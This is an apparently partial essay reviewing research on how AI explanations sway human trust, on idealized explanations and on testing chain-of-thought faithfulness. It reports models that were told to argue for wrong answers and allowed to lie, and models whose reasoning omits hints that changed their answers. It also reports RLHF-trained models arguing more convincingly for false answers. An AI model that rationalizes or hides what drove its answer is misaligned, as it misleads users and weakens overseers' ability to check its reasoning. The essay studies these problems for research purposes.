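People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that readers expect explanations in those fields to have an authoritative tone and plausible statistics. The medical questions may also have been harder for these participants, in which case the effects of subject and difficulty partly overlap.

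The style with the largest gap, 0.91 points, combined step-by-step reasoning, citations and statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. Flattery and emotional appeals generally earned less trust than neutral prose. The ranking of individual styles deserves little weight, though, because some will come out on top by luck. The four features allow 126 combinations, and 205 people rating 30 wrong answers each would give only about 50 ratings per combination. It is also unclear what the style gaps measure. The formula compares each style with a plain explanation, but according to the description of the experiment, right and wrong answers were explained with the same template.

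Participants in this study only rated the AI's answers and did not have to choose an answer themselves. Their ratings measure how willing they said they were to rely on the AI, which can differ a good deal from how much people actually rely on it.

### Following more advice without being right more often

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 participants make the decisions themselves. In one task, participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, and in the other, whether a person earned more than a set amount. They saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group got no explanation of the prediction. The other three got one in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and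 learned after each one whether it was right.

Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive, though the researchers had predicted it would fall. With 80 people per type of explanation, they could have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave a prediction alone. The mildly persuasive style produced a similar but less certain increase. The extreme style produced a smaller one, perhaps because exaggerated language put people off. In every group, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

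Reliance can rise without changing accuracy, and a short calculation shows how. Both tasks had two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction was right. If *p* is the share of the AI's predictions that are correct, then:

accuracy = p × P(follow | AI right) + (1 − p) × (1 − P(follow | AI wrong))

As a hypothetical example, if explanations raised readers' reliance on an AI from 85% to 88% when it is right and from 60% to 67% when it is wrong, their effect on readers' decisions would depend on how often the AI is right.

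| Share of AI predictions that are right | Readers' accuracy without explanations | Readers' accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| 70% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 95% | 82.8% | 85.3% |

Readers respond to the explanations in the same way in all three rows. Their likelihood ratio falls from 1.42 to 1.31, so they become worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. When the AI is usually right, following it more often makes up for this, and the explanations appear to help. An experiment in which most of the AI's answers are wrong will show that readers have become worse at this, but it will exaggerate the harm to people whose AI is rarely wrong.

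*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which innovations should go forward. Some evaluators had no AI help, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons. Here too, the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but their choices were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation, judged against experts' later in-depth ratings. Both groups with AI help did better than the evaluators who worked alone, so following an AI more often is not necessarily bad. But explanations would be a poor safeguard if they mainly increase agreement.

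### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations helped people make decisions about mushrooms. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that explanations typically gave no benefit over a prediction alone. The AI's accuracy can account for some of this variation, and the effort of checking may account for another part.

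In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that over-reliance is often a choice. People compare the effort of checking an answer with the effort of doing the task themselves and with what they stand to gain from being right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many will skip both and accept the answer.

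Five studies with 731 participants used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on an AI when they make its answers easier to check. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its explanation could show the route. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but checking whether a drawn route runs through a wall is quick. Explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes but made little difference on easy ones, where people could easily find the exit themselves. Making the explanations harder to read increased over-reliance, and paying people more for right answers reduced it.

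The explanations in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues had no such advantage. One of their examples is a 17-year-old who studies for five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class. Readers can easily verify an explanation that mentions these facts, because the facts are in the table in front of them. But verifying them gives readers no new information about whether the AI correctly predicted if the student passed.

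The effort of checking an answer may also help explain why people in the study by Fan and colleagues trusted wrong answers less in mathematics and logic, where a faulty step is sometimes visible on the page. It does not explain the similar result in politics and history, where readers presumably relied on what they already knew, since a false claim about a treaty looks much like a true one. In medicine, most people can't easily check an answer and don't know enough to recognize an error.

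These findings don't show that readers are careless, since the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues tried hard and still missed more errors after the model was trained with RLHF. More effort helps when there is something the reader can check.

### Whether readers learn from an adviser's record

A reader who cannot check individual answers might still learn from experience which adviser to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

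Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser was always right, a mixed one was right half the time, and an unhelpful one was always wrong. On the fifth, every adviser disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

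The first three experiments used students and GPT-4.5. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. Both experiments ended with a question on which participants had little confidence in their own answer. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. It also tested a one-line hint that named an answer without giving reasons. The fourth experiment used adults recruited online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, always with feedback.

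| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched to a helpful adviser's answer | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI, reader unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI, reader unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI, reader confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3. AI, reader confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3. One-line hint, reader confident and right | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
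| 3. One-line hint, reader confident and right | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4. AI, reader mostly confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4. Human, reader mostly confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Without feedback, readers did not learn which advisers to trust. In the second experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants, about the same share as one that had been right four times. In the third, the unhelpful adviser was somewhat more persuasive than the helpful one, though the difference could be due to chance.

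Participants did notice some problems. On the early questions in the second experiment, where they were confident, they accepted only 53% of the unhelpful adviser's disagreements, compared with 83% of the helpful adviser's. They also estimated afterwards that the helpful adviser had made fewer errors. They resisted particular false claims but did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Fan and colleagues similarly found that readers' trust in each answer depended mainly on its explanation and carried over little from earlier ones, although repeatedly spotting errors gradually lowered trust.

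Readers learned a good deal from feedback, but many still followed bad advice. In the first experiment, the unhelpful adviser persuaded 61% of participants even after the screen had confirmed four of its errors. People that unsure of their answers would switch about 40% of the time by chance. Participants relied on this adviser despite rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations for its errors, although the researchers had instructed the model to argue for wrong answers and allowed it to lie.

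Trust in the AI advisers started high but fell when they made errors. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 changed the participant's answer in 83% of first conversations that began with a disagreement, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record helped the AI but barely helped the humans, possibly because the humans often did not know the subject and explained even right answers badly. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, compared with about 5% for the AI.

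A good record also makes an adviser's next error more dangerous. In the first experiment, a previously helpful adviser persuaded 96% of participants when it argued for a false answer, about as many as when it argued for a true one. In the third, after four right answers with feedback, the adviser persuaded 67% of participants to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Anyone who has just seen an adviser be right four times has some reason to believe it the fifth time. But a record shows how often the adviser has been right, not which answer is wrong, and it becomes misleading if the questions get harder or the adviser's aims change.

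Marusich and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and explanations still increased reliance on wrong predictions. Their AI was right about 70% of the time, so participants could learn from its record that they should often follow it, but not when they shouldn't. The unhelpful adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was much easier to deal with, because anyone who noticed that it was always wrong could have chosen the other answer every time.

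Feedback in real life is usually poorer than in either experiment. Someone who takes career or investment advice may learn the outcome years later, and the advice will be only one of its causes. But the experiments may also have understated how much people can learn, since each participant had only five short conversations and no money at stake. People who use the same system for months may learn more, or may get used to agreeing with it.

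### How much it helps to argue for the truth

Readers would need less feedback if true answers were easier to argue for than false ones. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the first and last conversations of their experiments, where the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. When an AI disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.14. If the AI is right in half of such disagreements, a reader it persuades has a 53% chance of having moved to the right answer.

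The advantage depended on how confident the reader was beforehand. Their statistical model gives the following estimates.

| Reader's initial confidence | AI persuades when right | AI persuades when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

True explanations had no useful advantage over false ones among unsure readers, who are presumably the most likely to ask for advice. Confident readers did better, mainly because those who were already right kept their answers. But participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so a reader's confidence doesn't show that they are safe from being misled. Self-rated expertise in the subject did not predict resistance to being misled, but enjoying effortful thinking modestly did.

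The truth seems to have an advantage only when the AI gives reasons. One-line hints were no more effective when they were true, even with confident readers. This is some evidence in favour of explanations, because readers can look for faults in an argument. But reasons also provide more ways to persuade readers of a false answer. In the third experiment, where the last answer was always wrong, conversations changed 42% of participants' minds and hints only 17%. The design doesn't show how much of that difference came from the reasons and how much from the back-and-forth.

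One question had an answer that was easy to check. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but the AI sometimes had to argue for day 5, which anyone can refute by going back one day from day 10. GPT-4.5 abandoned that answer in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend it. This question accounted for nearly half of all the cases in which an AI gave up its assigned answer.

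Such surrenders account for part of the truth's advantage. When Jones and colleagues excluded them, the overall effect shrank and just missed statistical significance, although the pattern for confident readers remained. This protection may be disappearing, since GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then removed the questions that caused the most surrenders, but GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended false answers to the remaining questions.

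It is also uncertain whether true answers had an advantage because they were true. For most of these questions, the model would have given the true answer if nobody had assigned it a side, and models may argue better for answers they would have given anyway. If so, a model that reached a wrong answer by its own reasoning would argue for it with the same advantage, and readers would be worse off than these figures suggest. The results for human advisers are slightly reassuring, because they argued for true answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

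Readers might make better decisions if they heard from an opponent as well as the adviser. Jones and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which structured debate gave the truth a larger advantage than it had in their own conversations, where the reader had to find every fault in the argument unaided.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Readers may also accept explanations because they overestimate how well they understand them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the mechanism had exposed gaps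 that people did not know about. The drop was larger for devices than for facts, familiar procedures or the plots of films.

A fluent AI explanation, such as an account of why a drug suits a patient, may leave a reader unfamiliar with the subject feeling able to follow the reasoning. If the reader mistakes that feeling for having checked the argument, a plausible but wrong explanation will seem as well supported as a correct one.

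None of the experiments described here tested this. Danry and colleagues mention the illusion as background, but they asked participants only how much they knew about each topic and did not compare ratings of understanding before and after participants tried to explain it. Fan and colleagues measured trust, Marusich and colleagues measured decisions and confidence, and Jones and colleagues measured changes of mind.

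The illusion also cannot explain some of the results. Bare labels produced about 70% of the effect on beliefs about headlines, and one-line hints changed some confident readers' minds. Neither contained an explanation, so readers could not have overestimated how well they understood one. Deference to an AI must explain part of these results, and the illusion could at most account for the additional effect of giving reasons. But reasons may also persuade people by supplying new claims, true or false, whether or not people feel they understand them.

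A direct test would use the original method. Readers would rate their understanding after an AI's explanation, write out the argument in their own words without looking at it, and rate their understanding again before deciding whether to accept the answer. If the illusion matters, this exercise should lower acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. If acceptance falls equally for both, readers have only become more cautious. Jones and colleagues did ask participants to give a reason for their final choice after each conversation, and most participants in the first two experiments still adopted the adviser's answer. But writing a sentence or two to justify a choice is a much weaker exercise than reconstructing an argument step by step, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether it had changed how much they thought they understood.

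## What makes a simplified explanation faithful

Writing out an argument step by step can reveal what an explanation left out. But neither omissions nor false statements are enough on their own to make a simplified explanation unfaithful. Nobody could use a full account of the search behind one move by the chess engine Stockfish, and scientists explain a great deal with statements they know to be false.

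### Useful falsehoods

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas (R is a constant). It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does in a 25-litre container, but about 25% higher in a half-litre container.

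Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an *idealization*. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that idealizations are not temporary aids that scientists should later discard. For example, astronomers may treat a planet as a point with mass, and this falsehood is useful because the planet's internal structure hardly affects its orbit.

Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). Complex systems contain many causal patterns, and she argues that a model may have to distort some real causes to make one pattern visible. One of her examples is vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to bats that failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model treats the population as infinite and reproduction as asexual. Population size and sexual reproduction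 affect how real bats evolve, but including them would make the benefit of returning favours harder to see.

The bat model's kind of distortion is riskier than the gas law's because it affects things that make a difference, whereas the gas law distorts something that makes almost no difference under ordinary conditions. A Dutch case shows the risk. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a pollution model that the health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. People were using the model to work out who was responsible for the pollution, and this simplification, which was later dropped, shifted blame from highways to farms.

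### Idealized explanations of AI systems

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) applies this philosophy to methods such as LIME, which explains one decision at a time. LIME makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features mattered most for inputs like this one. The system may be a neural network with billions of connections, whose computation is very different from a weighted sum.

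Critics call the result a rationalization. As Fleisher reconstructs their argument, the explanation computes a different function from the original system and sometimes predicts different outputs, so it probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises but says the conclusion doesn't follow. The gas law also misdescribes how gases work and sometimes gives wrong predictions, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

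He argues that LIME offers the same benefits as a good scientific idealization. It is simple enough to follow, it marks some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and it focuses on changes that matter to its audience. A loan applicant, for instance, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision.

This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation must work the way the system does. But it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is good, and Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. Sullivan cites a comparison in which even the best method matched the original system's outputs only about 85% of the time. She also cites researchers who made LIME and a similar method, SHAP, hide the feature that mattered most.

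Concentrating on what the audience cares about can also hide the real reason for a decision. Suppose a bank's system rejects an applicant mainly because of her gender. An explanation meant to help her succeed next time would mention her debts instead, since she can pay those down. Sullivan accepts this as advice, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the decision. Fleisher would let an explanation leave out real causes that don't belong to the pattern of interest. A faithful simplification, in the sense used here, has to keep the factors the answer depended on, even if the reader would find others more useful.

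### Knowing where a simplification stops holding

A chemist knows not to trust the ideal gas law at high pressure, but someone who had learned only the formula would use it there and get the pressure wrong. Sullivan argues that the law succeeds mainly because its users generally know where it is inaccurate, whereas many people who receive AI explanations know little about how machine learning works. An explanation that informs an engineer could therefore mislead a loan applicant who doesn't know its limits.

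An explanation should state which cases it covers. For example, "Your income decided it" could become "for applicants with debts below this amount, income decides it". Sullivan also recommends testing whether users recognise that an explanation has limits, because a warning doesn't help users who don't take it in.

Stating the range in which a simplified explanation holds can be difficult. Physicists know where the ideal gas law fails because they can measure gases and compare the law with a more accurate equation. For a large neural network, often nobody knows where a simple explanation stops holding. A system optimized only for approval can also add a vague warning such as "other factors may apply", which makes the explanation sound more careful without identifying any case where it fails. A useful statement of the range gives specific cases in which the explanation fails, so that people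 can test them.

### A toy case

A system small enough to check by hand makes these ideas more exact. Suppose it scores each application on three features and approves it when

3a + 2b + 0.5c ≥ 3

An applicant has a = 1, b = 0.2 and c = 1. The score is 3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.9, so the system approves. It could explain its decision with "because of a" or "because of c".

The simplest test is to set the feature the explanation names to zero and see whether the decision changes. With a at zero, the score is 0.9 and the system rejects the application. With c at zero, the score is 3.4 and the system still approves it. "Because of a" therefore passes the test and "because of c" fails, although a reader who thinks c ought to matter may find the second more convincing.

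Sullivan describes the reverse test, which she calls *elimination*. It removes the features the explanation treats as irrelevant, separately and together, and the decision should stay the same. "Because of a" passes this test too, since a alone scores exactly 3. Two more applicants show why both tests are needed.

| Applicant | Full score | Without a | Without b | Without c | With a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
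| a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 1 | 3.9, approve | 0.9, reject | 3.5, approve | 3.4, approve | 3.0, approve |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.1, c = 1 | 3.1, approve | 0.7, reject | 2.9, reject | 2.6, reject | 2.4, reject |
| a = 1, b = 1.5, c = 1 | 6.5, approve | 3.5, approve | 3.5, approve | 6.0, approve | 3.0, approve |

The applicant in the middle row barely qualifies, and removing any one feature reverses the decision. "Because of a" passes the simple removal test, but it omits two other features the approval depended on. Elimination reveals the omission, because feature a alone scores only 2.4.

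In the last row, a and b are each enough for approval. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so the simple test implies that neither mattered. Elimination instead passes both "because of a" and "because of b", though each leaves out a sufficient cause. Removing a and b together gives the right answer, since the score falls to 0.5 and putting either one back restores the approval. A faithful explanation would be that a and b were each enough on their own.

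The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have eight possible combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, and a long document contains far more than thirty features that might have affected an answer.

The result also depends on what "removing" means. If a typical applicant has a = 0.8, removing a could mean replacing the first applicant's value with 0.8 instead of zero. The score would then be 3.3, and the system would still approve. So a changed the decision compared with a value of zero but not compared with a typical value, and a careful explanation has to make clear which comparison it uses.

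Because the rule is known, we can calculate the range in which the explanation holds. If c stays at 1, the first applicant's approval requires a only while b is below 1.25, because at 1.25 b and c reach 3 without a. "Because of a, as long as b is below 1.25" is a faithful simplification that a reader can check.

### Reasons that people make up

"Because of c" would be a rationalization if the system reached its decision through a and then offered c to support it. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when people do something similar without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons, and almost all denied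 that it could have affected them.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's accounts of what had influenced them with guesses by others who had only heard a description of the situation. The two often matched, whether or not the accounts were correct. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe their own reasons but infer them from common beliefs about what causes such choices. If so, made-up reasons sound right because listeners judge them by the same beliefs. A language model could also learn those beliefs from the human writing it is trained on.

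Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) criticized the stockings experiment, arguing that position may have affected choices only indirectly. If shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better, they were in a sense correct to deny choosing by position. But the shoppers' explanations would still not have helped anyone predict which pair they would choose if the order changed.

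In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments, rather than to improve solitary decisions. This would explain why people are so good at producing justifications and so readily look for points that support their own side, since such points help them persuade. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the bias towards one's own side is well documented.

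In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people evaluate others' arguments better than their own. If so, discussion should expose bad arguments. Mercier and Sperber point to a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About one person in ten solves it alone, but David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that about three-quarters of groups did. Anyone who finds the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Unsure readers in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no such demonstration, and the AI persuaded them about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

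### Why feeling that one understands is weak evidence

People often stop examining an explanation when it seems to make sense. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Ptolemy was confident that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe, and alchemists were presumably satisfied with their explanations.

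Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence. In one experiment he cites, people answered questions about causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85–90% of the time.

Hindsight can also make an explanation more persuasive. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were. Most people later remembered their estimates as closer to what happened than they had been. After three to six months, 84% showed this bias. Readers of an AI explanation usually see the answer too, so the reasoning may seem to lead to it more inevitably than it does.

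These experiments measured confidence and memory, not the feeling that an explanation produces, so Trout's conclusion is partly an inference. The philosopher Henk de Regt thought Trout was dismissing understanding altogether. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005) that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. His original paper allows for genuine understanding, but only when the explanation is accurate. The feeling can't show that an explanation is accurate, even for experts, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* makes a similar argument about scientists who overestimate how well they understand their own subjects.

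Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, is more sympathetic to people who rely on a sense of clarity. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought about a question enough, and this sense often serves as one. Nguyen cites an analysis that found trusting easily processed ideas works well when most of the ideas people meet are true. Trout's advice to rely on successful predictions instead suits scientists working over many years better than someone who has to decide today whether to take a drug.

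Anyone who learns to produce a sense of clarity can use it to stop people from looking further. Nguyen points out that manipulators have an advantage because they can make an account as clear as possible without worrying about accuracy. Elgin's idealizations also depart from the truth, but scientists choose them to get the world right overall. Readers can't see this difference in purpose from the text alone.

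This can happen without a manipulator. Nguyen suggests that a bureaucratic measure can spread because people find it satisfyingly clear, even if its designers only wanted to keep accounts. RLHF could favour clear explanations in the same way if raters approve an answer once they feel they understand it. Nguyen presents the claim about clarity as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

### Four questions for a reader

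Readers who need a quick way to decide when to stop can at least ask questions that a rationalization is more likely to fail than a faithful simplification is. The gas law, the toy case and the stockings suggest four such questions.

*Does the explanation predict new cases?* "Because of c" wrongly predicts that the applicant would fail without c. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures predicted that the model would go straight again after the men and women changed places, but it swerved. A reader can test a chatbot's explanation by changing a detail given as decisive, or one left out, and asking again in a new conversation. Repeating the question helps, because one changed answer may be due to chance. The next section covers measured tests that researchers have developed from this idea.

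A faithful simplification should stay consistent when the reader asks for more detail. At low pressure, for example, adding terms to the gas law for the interactions between molecules barely changes the result. "Because of a" also holds up, since a contributed 3 points and the rest only 0.9. "Because of c" does not, since c contributed half a point and the system has to bring in a to explain the approval. A contradiction is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but consistency proves little, because a fluent model can invent details that fit together. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reading model argued more coherently for wrong answers after RLHF.

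A simplified explanation should state where it fails in terms the reader can test, such as "as long as b is below 1.25" rather than "other factors may apply." The stated limit may be wrong, so the reader should try a case on each side of it. If the system can't name any case in which its explanation would fail, the reader doesn't know how far to trust it.

*Could an equally good explanation have supported the opposite answer?* Suppose the system had rejected the first applicant and explained that b was only 0.2. That explanation is as true as saying that c was high, and might sound as reasonable. If a reader would accept either answer when given an explanation of this kind, their acceptance is no evidence of which answer is right, and the likelihood ratio is 1. A reader can ask for the best case for the other answer and compare the two, much as judges do in a debate. But a strong case for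 the other answer doesn't prove that the original explanation was unfaithful. A doctor may honestly report what decided a close call between surgery and medication, even if a colleague could argue well for the other treatment.

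## Testing whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer

In the toy case, anyone could remove a feature and recalculate the score, because the whole rule fits on one line. Nobody can write down the rule a large language model follows, so researchers test its explanations indirectly, by changing the question and seeing how the answer changes, or by tracing activity inside the network.

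Researchers can test both the reasoning a model writes before it answers and the explanation it writes afterward. Many current models write out reasoning first, often called a *chain of thought*. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and each new piece depends on everything before it, so the chain of thought can influence the answer, but an explanation written afterward cannot.

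Neither kind is necessarily faithful. The answer may be effectively determined before the reasoning begins, or the text may omit the steps that produced it. After answering, a model can give whatever reasons people normally give for such an answer, as the shoppers did with the stockings. But an explanation written afterwards can still correctly report what the answer depended on.

### Planting a hint

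Researchers usually can't see what influenced a model's answer, but they can add an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". If the added line changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation has to mention that line.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to explanations that don't match how a model reached its answer. In their experiments, models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also tested whether models mention hints in the prompt that influence their answers. It found that they don't always do so.

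Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, measured how often an AI reader could detect a hint's influence on a model's answer. The reader saw the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and predicted how that model would have answered without the hint. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the reader caught only 12% of the cases in which the hint had changed the answer, and it raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The 12% figure may differ from the rate at which gpt-oss-120b admitted using the hint, because the reader may have missed some admissions.

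At these rates, a reader who finds no sign of a hint in the reasoning learns almost nothing about whether the hint changed the answer. Suppose hints change 35% of answers, as some did when Hase and Potts tested them on a different set of questions. If the AI reader catches 12% of those cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, then 33% of the answers it doesn't flag still depended on the hint, only slightly below the 35% among all answers.

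Hint tests also become less useful as models improve. If a model ignores the Stanford professor's hint, researchers have nothing to detect, but the model's explanations of other answers may be no more faithful than before. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's report on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

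### Looking inside the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

They found two calculations running side by side inside the network. One estimated the size of the sum as roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The network combined these results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without carrying a 1.

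Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone specifying one. Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock.

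The school explanation is still a good way to learn addition, and it predicts the model's answers well because both methods give the right sum. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the model is likely to make mistakes. A child who forgets to carry makes mistakes only on sums that need a carry, whereas the model would presumably make them wherever its rough estimate was too far off, whether or not the sum needed a carry.

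These calculations are hard to find because each unit in a network takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute network to imitate part of the original, using 30 million units, or *features*, that are easier to read. They then traced which features affected which others on a particular question and drew a graph of the main connections.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by altering the corresponding activity in the original. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered Austin. When they replaced its internal activity for Texas with that for California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model had identified the state as a step toward naming the capital.

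Such experiments can also support an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which other symptom a doctor should check for in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and severe abdominal pain. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the answer, although the question never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. Although Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, the explanation correctly named something the answer depended on.

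An intervention like this can show that a factor mattered, but not that it was the only one. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. If a graph contains no trace of a patient's race, race may still have affected the answer through a part of the network that the substitute doesn't capture. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The published diagrams are themselves simplified explanations, since the researchers decide by hand which features to group and what to call them.

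### Reading the reasoning as a story

Most readers have no such tools and must work out from the text which steps led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this. They took reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for primary-school arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and had the model generate a later sentence again. The settings made the model give the same output for the same input, so any difference came from the removal. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, the removed sentence had influenced it.

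Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a technical education or familiarity with AI reasoning. The most popular answer was right on only about 40% of the questions.

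In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. That sentence depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Readers might expect it to depend instead on the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the remark, the model started to discuss what it should find first.

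That example also suggests a limit to the test. Removing the remark changed what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it would have changed the model's answer for the total distance. Removing the sentence about the 60 metres did little because the model could still read the figure in the question. The toy case had the same problem when either of two features was enough for approval. A reader could therefore understand why the answer follows from the facts but fail to predict how the text would continue.

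The result is still evidence against treating reasoning text as a record of which step produced which, though the problem may be worse for some models than others. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on R1's reasoning but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is below chance. The test used about 25 questions per model, all on easy arithmetic, so a different set of questions could change both figures.

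### Predicting the answer to a changed question

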